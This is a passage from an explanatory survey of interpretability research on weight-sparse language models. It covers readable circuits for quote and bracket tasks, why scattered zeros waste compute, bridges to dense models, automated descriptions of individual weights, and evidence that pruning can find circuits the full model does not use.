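| More weights in total, same number nonzero | Better | Smaller |
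| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

The second row is the most encouraging result in the study, because both measures improve. A likely reason is that a larger model has more places to put its nonzero weights. Picking one position out of 100 takes about 7 bits and one out of 1,000 takes about 10, so making the network ten times larger adds about 3 bits per nonzero weight. A larger model also has more units, so fewer features have to share them. The larger network needs a longer description even though its circuits are shorter, which is another sign that having a short description and having short circuits are different kinds of simplicity.

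Counting edges favours sparse models partly by definition. If ten surviving nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, however simple the computation is, while a sparse model may have 15. The measure isn't unfair, because anyone explaining the dense circuit has to account for all 100 weights, but it would be useful to know whether sparse models also need fewer nodes.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on a collection of simple English stories and counted nodes. The last column follows from the two before it.

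| Channels | Share of weights nonzero | Nonzero weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million | about 32 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million | about 260 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million | about 450 million |

On two tasks that require matching a pronoun to a name, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On a third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So the result mostly holds on English text and with a different count. However, Drori also argues that circuits found by pruning can misrepresent what the full model does.

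In the original study, Gao and colleagues also restricted each node in a circuit to two values and measured how much the task loss increased. If a circuit still works under this restriction, a person only has to explain when each node is on, not how strongly. The results were noisy. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed generally made the increase in loss smaller, just as it had made circuits smaller. But with the total number of weights fixed, having more nonzero weights also reduced the increase, whereas it had made circuits larger. Perhaps a model with very few connections has to pack more information into the exact value that each one carries. If so, the sparsest models have the fewest edges to explain, but each edge needs a longer explanation.

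Adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity improved the frontier, but too much made it worse.

### Closing a string

The clearest circuit belongs to the quotation-mark task. In Python, a string that opens with a single quote has to close with one, and the same goes for double quotes. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account by the same researchers, describes how it works in four steps:

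1. When the model reads the opening quote, one channel marks a single quote and another marks a double quote.
2. Two units in the first layer combine these channels. One, the detector, responds to either kind of quote. The other, the classifier, is positive for one kind and negative for the other.
3. At the end of the string, an attention layer finds the token where the detector was on and copies the classifier's value from there.
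4. That value raises the probability of the matching closing quote.

Step 3 depends on how an attention layer selects between tokens. The current token has a number called a query, and each earlier token has two numbers, called a key and a value. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get a score for each earlier token. It turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. It then multiplies each value by its token's share and adds up the results.

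In this circuit, the key comes from the detector, the value comes from the classifier, and the query is practically constant. Suppose the query is 1 and the key is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. The opening quote then gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 20), or 99.3%, of the attention. The result is almost exactly the classifier's value at the opening quote, however many words lie in between.

This small circuit does the task with the rest of the model switched off, and deleting its few edges from the full model makes the model fail. Gao and colleagues also checked the claim that the query is constant, which is approximately true. Fixing the query at one value across all kinds of code increased the loss by 0.000026 per token, less than a fifth of the increase from zeroing the signal.

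One channel in this circuit has a clear meaning beyond the task. Across the training text, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero everywhere else. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example because it is unusually clean.

### Counting brackets

The bracket counter is a harder case. It tracks nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. One attention layer writes this average to a single channel, and a later attention layer uses it to choose between one closing bracket and two.

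Suppose the model closes with two brackets whenever the average is above 0.08. (The numbers in this table are made up to illustrate the problem.)

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets used to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Comment with two stray brackets, then a flat list | 3 | 24 | 0.125 | Two (wrong) |

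The third row is the error on long lists, which dense models also make. The fourth row is another prediction from the same explanation. Gao and colleagues confirmed it on the sparse model by putting a misleading comment before a flat list.

These predictions are better evidence than the neatness of the diagram, because someone who made up a plausible story about the weights would be unlikely to make the same predictions.

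The bracket circuit is more complicated than the account of it. The account uses six channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left out another 11 attention channels and 48 units, which have 1,217 more connections. Some of what they left out is redundant. For example, a second attention layer mostly amplifies the average that the first has already written. Removing the second layer's contribution raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a scaled copy of the first layer's output raised the loss by only 0.0007. To get the simple version, they deleted the second layer's contribution and scaled up the first's to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if people use it freely.

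For a third task, Gao and colleagues could explain only part of the circuit. When a variable called "current" is created as a set or a string, one attention layer copies the variable's name onto the token that shows its type. When "current" appears again later, another attention layer matches it to that copied name and copies the type to the later position. The parts involved have 100 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think this circuit and the bracket counter would both be hard to find without prompts designed for the task.

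All 20 tasks follow rules that a programmer could state in a sentence or two, so one could expect a readable network, as with Breakout and Euclid's method. The sparse models show that training can find such readable solutions by itself, inside a model that has also learned to predict code in general. This is not evidence that the parts of language without a known rule become readable too. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description."

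### Why scattered zeros are expensive

A language model with 99.9% of its weights set to zero needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an equally capable dense model. It could in principle skip nearly all its arithmetic, but current chips can't skip scattered zeros efficiently.

The fastest parts of a graphics chip, called tensor cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A block can have up to 128 by 256 entries, or 32,768. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, at random positions, a block of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights. The chance that it contains none is about e^(−33), so the chip has practically no empty blocks to skip. It has to fetch and multiply more than 32,700 zeros to use about 33 weights.

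The chip's general-purpose units can handle weights one at a time, but they are much slower. On Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, the tensor cores perform about 989 trillion operations per second and all the other units together about 60 trillion. The slower units therefore finish sooner only if they have less than about a sixteenth of the work to do. In practice, Gao and colleagues found them faster when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Some chips also have a mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This mode can at most double the speed, and the gain was usually smaller.

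Training is a harder problem than running the finished model:

- The method has to know which zero weights deserve to return, so it calculates an adjustment for every weight, including the zeros. This calculation multiplies two dense matrices.
- The training algorithm stores running averages for every weight, again including the zeros. Discarding most of them made training noticeably worse.
- The models start dense and become sparse only gradually, so for much of training there are fewer zeros to skip.

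Gao and colleagues think these training problems can be solved, but they don't think models with scattered zeros can ever be as efficient as dense ones. A chip built for scattered zeros would need wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

Part of the inefficiency comes from training methods rather than from chips. For example, many units become permanently inactive and use compute without any benefit. To limit this, Gao and colleagues kept at least four nonzero weights in each unit, though they aren't sure they would do so again.

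A rough calculation suggests that most of a sparse model's compute goes into multiplying by zeros. Suppose a sparse model has one nonzero weight in 1,000 and needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally good dense model. If nearly all of that compute goes into multiplying by weights, then the multiplications by nonzero weights take between 10% and 100% as much arithmetic as the whole dense model. This is only a guess at where the compute goes, but it agrees with the earlier example of a layer that computes 100,000 ANDs, where the readable version needed so much compute only because of its zeros.

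Zero activations are easier to exploit than zero weights, but the gains so far are small. Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* describes software that skips inactive units in models with billions of weights. Nearly all the relevant values were zero, but training and running the models became only a little over 20% faster. The savings in memory and energy were larger. To make models more readable, some later designs, such as *Sparse Transformer* (2026), limit the number of active units instead of the number of nonzero weights.

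The problem gets worse as models get larger. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 20 million nonzero weights has 20 billion weights in total, and training has to store and update all of them. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method can't produce readable versions of the most capable models.

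Leo Gao, who led the project, acknowledges this in a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. For Gao, the advantage of zero weights is certainty. If two nodes have no connection, neither can interfere with the other, and researchers don't have to work out whether a small weight matters, as Turner and colleagues had to. Gao writes that this certainty "comes at a terrible cost", and describes having to train a new model as a drawback that researchers accept because the approach makes the circuits so clean.

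### Bridges to an existing dense model

Even if a sparse model can't replace a dense one, it might help explain it. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a sparse model to follow the computation of an existing dense model layer by layer. They connected each pair of matching layers with a bridge made of two translators, one that converts the dense model's channels into the sparse model's and one that does the reverse.

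Besides predicting code, the sparse model and the bridges have to satisfy three conditions:

- Translating the channels of either model should give roughly the channels of the other.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over from there, the output should match the dense model's.
- The same should be true if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

Ideally, one could swap any combination of layers between the two models. With L layers there are 2^L combinations, so they trained only on those with a single switch from one model to the other.

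A bridge makes it possible to edit the dense model by way of the sparse one. A person finds a readable channel in the sparse model, decides how its value should change, and translates the change:

$$\text{change in dense channels} = s \times (\text{change in the sparse channel}) \times (\text{that channel's row in the bridge})$$

Here s is a strength between 0 and 1. The row has one number for each dense channel, so a change to one readable channel becomes a pattern of changes across many unreadable ones.

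Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the first, the input was a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single-quoted string and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second, the input was a line ending in "return True", which a new line should follow. They changed a channel that is strongly negative on lines starting with "if", "while" or "except", which need a colon at the end. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

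These experiments show that the dense model contains a pattern that affects its choice of quotation mark, and that the sparse model can help people find it. They are weaker evidence that the dense model works out the type of quote by the same steps as the sparse one, because Gao and colleagues chose the channels by hand and trained the bridges specifically to make translated values work in the dense model. They also found that sparse and dense models do badly on largely the same tokens, with a correlation about as high as that between two dense models trained from different random starts. But some tokens are harder to predict than others, and two models using quite different methods would both do badly on those.

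The errors on long nested lists are better evidence of a shared method because they occur exactly where the sparse model's circuit predicts, but they come from only one task.

Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to use sparse models despite the compute they require. Researchers could build a series of them up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and learn which circuit patterns to look for in larger models. Or they could train a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those that might lead a model to deceive someone. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits the matrices of an existing dense model into sparse factors instead of using bridges.

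### A sparse core with a dense output

Another way to reduce the loss of accuracy is to make only part of the model sparse. The last step of a language model turns its channels into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If that step were dense and everything before it sparse, people could still read the circuits that compute the channels' values, while the output layer could use as many weights as necessary.

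*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, attributes to Drori a model with a sparse reasoning core coupled to a dense output head, and reports that this design recovers more of the frontier than making the whole model sparse. Drori instead describes sparse models trained alongside a dense one and connected to it by bridges. He calls the bridges a bad choice in hindsight because none of his results needed them.

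His weight counts also seem to rule out a dense output layer, unless they exclude that layer. With 4,096 channels, a dense output layer needs 4,096 weights for every token in the vocabulary. The sparsest model has 0.9 million nonzero weights in total, enough for only 220 tokens even if the rest of the model had none. Neither work reports an experiment comparing a dense output layer with a sparse one.

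The idea is still reasonable, and the original models include a limited version of it, the table of token pairs. This table is dense and affects the output directly, and Gao and colleagues found that it lowers the loss. It stays readable because each entry concerns one pair of tokens. The entries of a dense output layer would be as easy to read only if each channel feeding into it had a clear meaning. Otherwise the design would have a readable core and an unreadable last step, the reverse of a prototype network.

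## Whether sparse weights can be read, and whether the reading is correct

Gao and colleagues spent about a day explaining each circuit by hand, which is too slow to cover a whole model. A weight with a clear job in one circuit may also do something else in other text. For example, the four central parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. It would be more useful to know how many of the nonzero weights a person could understand across all the text the model handles. Someone also has to check that each reading is correct.

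### How many weights have a job one can describe

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated the reading. They took one weight at a time:

1. Run the model on a body of text twice, once as usual and once with the weight set to zero, and measure how much the prediction changes at each token.
2. Collect the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, along with the eight tokens on either side of each.
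3. Show these passages to a language model, which writes 100 short Python functions. Each one is a guess at when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".
4. Score every function and keep the best.

To score a function, they switch the weight off everywhere except at the tokens the function picks out, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. Let L₀ be the normal loss and L_off the loss with the weight off everywhere. L_in is the loss with the weight on only at the tokens the function picks out, and L_out the loss with it on only at the others. Then

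$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{in} - L_0}{L_{off} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{out} - L_0}{L_{off} - L_0}$$

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. With the weight on only at the tokens the function picks out, the loss is 0.0001 above normal, so recovery is 90%. With the weight on only at the other tokens, the loss is 0.0009 above normal, so the inverse is 10%. A weight passes if recovery is at least 75%, the inverse is at most 25% and the function picks out no more than half of all tokens. Without the last condition, a function that picks out every token would score perfectly for any weight. Picking 40% of the tokens at random repairs about 40% of the damage, so random guesses should fall well short of passing.

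Given enough passages, a language model will usually find some pattern in them, so the descriptions also have to work on new text. In the strictest version of this test, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each description on ten new samples and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high. They tested two dense models and two sparse ones, one from Gao and colleagues and one that Drori trained on simple stories.

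| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the sampled nonzero weights, all from the layers of ordinary units. The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. The last column is the most reliable. About one in eight dense weights seemed readable on the text that the descriptions came from, but nearly all of these failed the strictest test. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same text, and the sparse one scores about six times higher.

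Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a zero weight is trivially readable because it does nothing, and conclude that most of a sparse model's weights have an explanation. That is true but doesn't help much. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the others pass, 99.15% of all weights have an explanation, but 85% of the nonzero weights have none.

### What the other weights may be doing

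Many of the weights that fail have almost no effect. If removing a weight changes the loss by less than a millionth, the measurement is mostly noise and no description can score reliably. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test.

Other weights may have a clear job that the functions can't express. Most functions check a single token, and even the longer ones rarely extend beyond two or three neighbouring tokens. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best function limited to the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. A function that could use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83 and passed. A weight that matters whenever a passage refers to a person would fail however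 many earlier tokens the function used, because the functions work on tokens and can't test for meaning.

Pass rates also depend on the language model used, differing by up to 30 percentage points among the four that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried. Stronger language models did better, which is a good reason to treat 15% and 10% as lower limits. The sparse models had higher pass rates than the dense ones with all four. Some of the remaining weights presumably do several unrelated things and have no short description, but we can't tell from the study how many.

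Even for a weight that passes, the function gives only the places where the weight matters, not what it does there. The researchers tried to explain what the weights do for one unit in the sparse story model. The unit's activity suggests that it detects verbs of speech such as "whispered". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, 66 of them too weak to analyse. Of the other 20, six turn the unit up at words like "said" and "shouted", and three turn it down at words like "thought" and "believed", which are easy to confuse with verbs of speech. Most of the rest respond to punctuation. The unit's activity alone would not reveal these separate roles, though not all of the 20 descriptions passed the test.

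### Circuits in dense models have few units but many connections

Sparse training takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether dense models are as tangled as most researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model with eight billion weights. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked the model's units by their estimated contribution to the choice of verb, kept the top ones and held the rest at their average values.

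They then scored each circuit in two ways. The first score, which they call faithfulness, measures how much of the full model's preference the circuit reproduces while the rest of the model is frozen. If the full model prefers "are" to "is" by 4 points, and has no preference when every unit is frozen, a circuit that prefers "are" by 3.6 points scores 90%. This measures only the circuit's result, so a high score doesn't prove that the circuit works as it does in the full model. The second score comes from freezing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running, which should remove the preference.

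Together, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 units per token did almost perfectly on both scores. Researchers need about as many when they first train a separate network to extract cleaner features. Earlier studies missed this partly because they examined each layer's output, which mixes the contributions of its units. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important units and removed connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep the score above 80%. No person can follow that many. The sparse model's quotation-mark circuit has nine connections, but the ratio between the two figures means little because they come from different tasks and very different models.

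One can learn a lot from the units alone. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found 257 important units. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" units made the model name the capitals of other states, and changing a group's strength altered the answer for five of the six groups. This is good evidence that the units have roughly the roles their labels suggest, although the researchers chose the 23 by hand and left out the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

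So nobody needs to train a sparse model just to find out which units matter for a task. The reason to train one is to get few connections, and there may be ways to do that with less training. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, by Yan and colleagues, approximates a table of weights W in an existing model by a product AB of two sparse tables. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, acts as a new unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few places. Circuits made of these units needed fewer connections than circuits from other methods that replaced the same table equally well, and fitting the tables took less than 1% of the data. The method worked on a single table in a model with 27 billion weights, but Yan and colleagues replaced all the tables in the layers at once only in the smallest version of GPT-2. If the method scales to whole large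 models, it will be a strong argument against training sparse models from scratch, though the comparisons are mostly of the number of connections and don't test whether people can read them.

Pruning a trained model doesn't seem to be enough to make its circuits simpler. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a transformer image classifier, retrained it, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes. The circuits took up 15.0% of the nodes on average in the original model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the pruned models. The pruned models' circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. Zhang suspects that a network trained with few weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that a dense network has already organised. Nobody has confirmed this by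 training the same image classifier sparse from the start.

### Pruning can find circuits that aren't there

Drori published a replication of the sparse-model work in February 2026. The circuits he found looked readable, but when he tested whether the full models worked that way, he found several reasons to doubt it.

The most striking result comes from a nonsense task. In the ordinary task, the model reads something like "when Leo went home," and must continue with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was harder to find, but 30 is still very few.

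This can happen because choosing which nodes to keep is a kind of training. There are about 2^290 ways to pick 30 nodes out of 10,000, and the search only has to find one that links ten names to two words. Drori cites earlier work in which similar methods got networks with random weights to perform well on images. A small circuit that does a task is therefore weak evidence that the full model does the task the same way.

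Nodes can also change their role when pruning removes the nodes around them. One node was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In a third case, an attention layer in the full model attended from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had lost the parts that direct attention, so it averaged over all tokens equally. It still worked because the nodes it kept were almost inactive except on names. Even a correct reading of this circuit would therefore give a wrong account of how the full model finds the name.

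Drori's most useful test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". During the search for a circuit, the two names always had opposite genders, so using the gender of the first name and using the opposite of the second name's gender both gave the right answer every time. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender.

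| First name | Second name | Right word | First-name rule | Second-name rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo | Peter | him | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | her | him |

The full model gave the right word an average probability of 89% when the genders differed and 81% when they were the same, so it can't have relied on the second-name rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well enough on the opposite-gender sentences. Many of these circuits gave the right word a probability near zero when the genders matched. They had the wrong rule, and neither their size nor their score on the original sentences revealed it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it "circuit non-uniqueness" when different circuits keep nearly all of a model's performance on a task. Drori's circuits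 also disagree with each other on new sentences.

### How much of this is the fault of the method?

Drori says that the results show a flaw in the pruning method and provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. A sparse model could have clean, readable circuits even if the pruning method returns something else.

Drori's version of the search also differed from the original in that it set removed nodes to zero instead of freezing them at their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a part of a network. If a unit's output is normally between 5 and 6, for instance, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

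Another loophole arises because transformers rescale their channels to a standard overall size. If pruning makes the channels ten times smaller, the rescaling makes whatever is left ten times larger, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. In one model they also did better on same-gender sentences, but in a smaller model they did worse, so this loophole isn't the whole explanation.

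The way researchers compare circuits has a similar weakness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of equally large circuits and checked whether the usual score was higher for the one that better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. For circuits that four automatic methods had found in dense language models, the worse circuit scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs when the removed parts were set to their values on another prompt. In a separate set of circuits for a task about comparing years, the error rate was 4.4% with that method but 53.4%, worse than chance, when the removed parts were set to zero. Part of this increase comes from the study's design, because Geng and colleagues also used values from other prompts to decide which circuit was better. But when they restored some of the model's original signals in 100 of the wrongly ranked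 pairs, 96 were ranked correctly.

### Removing the other parts in many combinations

One remedy is to test a circuit with different combinations of the other parts removed, instead of all of them at once. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay about the same whichever of the supposedly unimportant parts are removed, even when the combination is chosen to do as much damage as possible.

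To see why this is stricter, suppose node A adds 3 to the score for "is" after a male name, and node B subtracts 3 in the same cases. In the full model they cancel out. A circuit that keeps A and removes B predicts "is" after male names, even though the full model never would. If B were unimportant, turning it back on wouldn't change the output, but the score drops from 3 to 1.5 with B halfway on and to 0 with B fully on. Drori's nonsense circuit would fail this test because one of the combinations leaves every part in place, and the full model doesn't do the nonsense task.

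The requirement also rules out a more elaborate kind of cheating. One could invent a separate set of weights for each training input that gives the right output for that input alone, and call all the other sets unimportant. Each set would explain its own input perfectly, but together they would be a lookup table. This method fails if the sets for other inputs may also be present, because they interfere with each other.

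Bushnaq and colleagues used this idea to split the weights of a dense language model with 67 million weights into simple pieces. The split used about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 mattered for an average token. Describing the model by the pieces that matter is much shorter but moderately less accurate. When they partly removed the unimportant pieces at random, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training.

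The results were much worse when an algorithm searched for the most damaging combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces. The difference from the original predictions, where 0 means no change, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. These pieces could therefore completely change the output.

It isn't clear how strict the test should be. Suppose 10,000 unimportant pieces each shift a score by 0.001, half of them up and half down. Removing them all leaves the score unchanged, and removing a random selection hardly changes it. But an opponent who removes only those that push the score down raises it by 5. Most people wouldn't reject an explanation for leaving out such tiny effects. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which removals anyone is likely to make in practice, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

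Other checks are less demanding. Zhang limited the rescaling loophole and trained each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. A circuit trained on the correct answers can score better by fixing the model's errors, which makes it a worse account of the model. Zhang then removed 70% of the image classifier's weights without retraining it, and restored only the missing weights that belonged to the original circuit for one class. For alligators, the removal had cut accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92%. Across all classes, restoring the circuit's weights undid 93% of the damage, measured using the probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. The circuits clearly contained what each class depended on, but they had about 11,000 nodes each, which was too many for anyone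 to read.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

Testing more combinations of removals might not catch the second-name rule if all the sentences have names of opposite genders, so one also needs different sentences. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that the problem extends beyond pruning. They trained small transformers to match brackets of 20 kinds, nested up to ten deep, and then simplified the models in ways researchers often use to make them easier to understand.

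To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. One attention layer computes each token's nesting depth, and the next uses the depth to find the right bracket. Friedman and colleagues compressed the numbers that determine where this second layer attends, keeping only the four directions in which they varied most. On familiar patterns of brackets, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have thought the original generalised worse than it did.

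Another simplification made the layer attend only to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading its attention over several. The simplified model matched the original even on new patterns, but not on brackets nested more deeply than in training. There the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified model did slightly better. This simplification therefore had the opposite fault, making the original look more reliable than it was, which is more dangerous if someone is using the explanation to decide whether a network is safe to use.

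The first fault probably occurs because compression keeps whatever varies most in familiar data. The strongest signals included whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is often enough to find the right bracket in easy cases. Compression lost the weaker signals for finer differences in depth, which the original model needed in harder cases. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but compression could still lose a signal that is weak but important.

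Larger models trained on Java code showed a similar gap when Friedman and colleagues tested them on other programming languages. The gap was widest for predictions that depend on one exact earlier token, such as repeating a variable's name. When the researchers simplified one part of a model that helps with these predictions, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of them in Java and on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The models were still small and the researchers simplified one part at a time, so an account of a whole circuit could go wrong in more ways.

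A network's test accuracy therefore doesn't show whether an explanation of it is correct. In Drori's experiment, the model usually picked the right word for two people of the same gender, while the second-name rule predicts it would always pick the wrong one. Testing the explanation requires comparing its predictions with what the network does, including the network's mistakes.

That test has to include cases where competing explanations disagree. A few sentences about two men would have distinguished the two rules, but more sentences about a man and a woman would not have. The account of the bracket counter passed such a test when it predicted the errors on long lists. The descriptions of individual weights have not yet been tested this way. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked them on new text, but it came from the same source as the text the descriptions were based on.

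## How the cost of readable design changes with model size

Even when people can read a small model correctly, they may be unable to build a large one that is as readable. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had trouble keeping the circuits readable as their models grew. Four designs from 2026 aim to use less compute by leaving most of the weights dense and making another part of the model readable, such as the units active on a given token or the last step before the output.

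For large models, how the extra compute changes with model size matters more than how much is needed at any one size. A design that always takes ten times the usual compute is expensive, but a rich enough developer could use it at any size. If the multiple grows with model size, readable models will fall further behind ordinary ones as models get larger. In the best case, the amount of extra compute stays about the same at every size, so it becomes negligible for large enough models.

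### Many units, few of them active

*Sparse Transformer* describes a language model for simple English stories, with five layers and 256 channels. Each layer of ordinary units has M × 256 of them. Only the K units with the highest values keep their values, and the rest output zero. With M = 32 and K = 8, only eight of the layer's 8,192 units are active on any one token.

The researchers trained 35 models with different values of M and K, and a simple formula fits their test losses well:

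$$\text{loss} = 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015}$$

Cutting K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or 1.032, so it rises by about 3%. To undo this, M has to grow until M^0.038 has risen by the same factor, which means making the layers wider by a factor of

$$8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

The uncertainty in the two exponents allows values from about 1.9 to 3. Because the formula multiplies the effects of M and K, the penalty for sparsity is 3% at every width. This constant penalty is mildly encouraging, but all the models had the same number of layers and channels, so it shows little about larger models. Very wide layers also wasted more units. With K = 8, about 23% were practically never active at M = 64, compared with 3.5% at M = 32.

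The factor of 2.3 understates the extra resources that readability requires, because a model with K = 64 is already sparse. A dense model needs only M = 4 to match the loss of the readable model with M = 32, so the readable model has eight times as many units. It must also calculate a value for every unit before picking the eight highest. Based on the layer sizes, and excluding the output layer, the readable model does about three times as much arithmetic per token as the dense model if the software then skips the inactive units, and nearly six times as much if it doesn't.

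To measure readability, the researchers had a language model describe a unit based on the passages that activate it most strongly. The model then had to identify which of 20 other passages activate the unit using only that description, a test on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Average score for 100 units |
|---|---|
| Sparse (M = 32, K = 8) | 0.866 |
| Dense, equal loss (M = 4) | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width (M = 32) | 0.667 |

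Most of the gain therefore comes from sparsity rather than extra width. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the researchers found a circuit of 11 units that was nearly enough to predict "eat". Setting its hunger unit to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and words such as "spin" more likely. This effect is better evidence that the model uses the circuit than the circuit's small size is, since Drori showed that a search can easily find a small circuit that the full model doesn't use.

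A further experiment suggests why readable layers have to be wide. The researchers trained a dense layer with an eighth as many units to imitate one of the sparse layers, and it did so fairly closely. But each dense unit drew mainly on about 150 sparse units, often with unrelated meanings. One dense unit responded to parts of the body, verbs after "they" and expressions of time, among other things. Superposition predicts this kind of mixing, and here it appears in a layer that processes real sentences.

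The sparse model's weights are still dense, with 256 going into each unit and 256 coming out. A reader can tell when a unit is active, but working out why requires accounting for all 256 incoming weights.

### Directions calculated from a feature's number

Wide layers take a lot of memory in larger models. Mack and colleagues wanted each layer to choose a few active features from a huge list. Each feature needs a direction, meaning a list of numbers that says how much it adds to each channel. When they tried storing the directions for a model of 1.3 billion weights, the total came to 14.2 billion weights and the model ran out of memory. Their design, the ParityTransformer, stores none of them and calculates each direction from the feature's number:

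1. Write the feature's number in binary. Feature 5, for example, is 101.
2. For each channel, look only at certain binary digits, which a fixed table specifies.
3. Count the ones among those digits. An even count gives the channel a plus sign and an odd count a minus sign.

All the entries in a direction have the same size, so the signs are all that matters. With three binary digits and eight channels, features 5 and 6 look like this:

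| Digits to look at | None | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd, 3rd | 1st | 1st, 3rd | 1st, 2nd | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 5 (101) | + | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| Feature 6 (110) | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |

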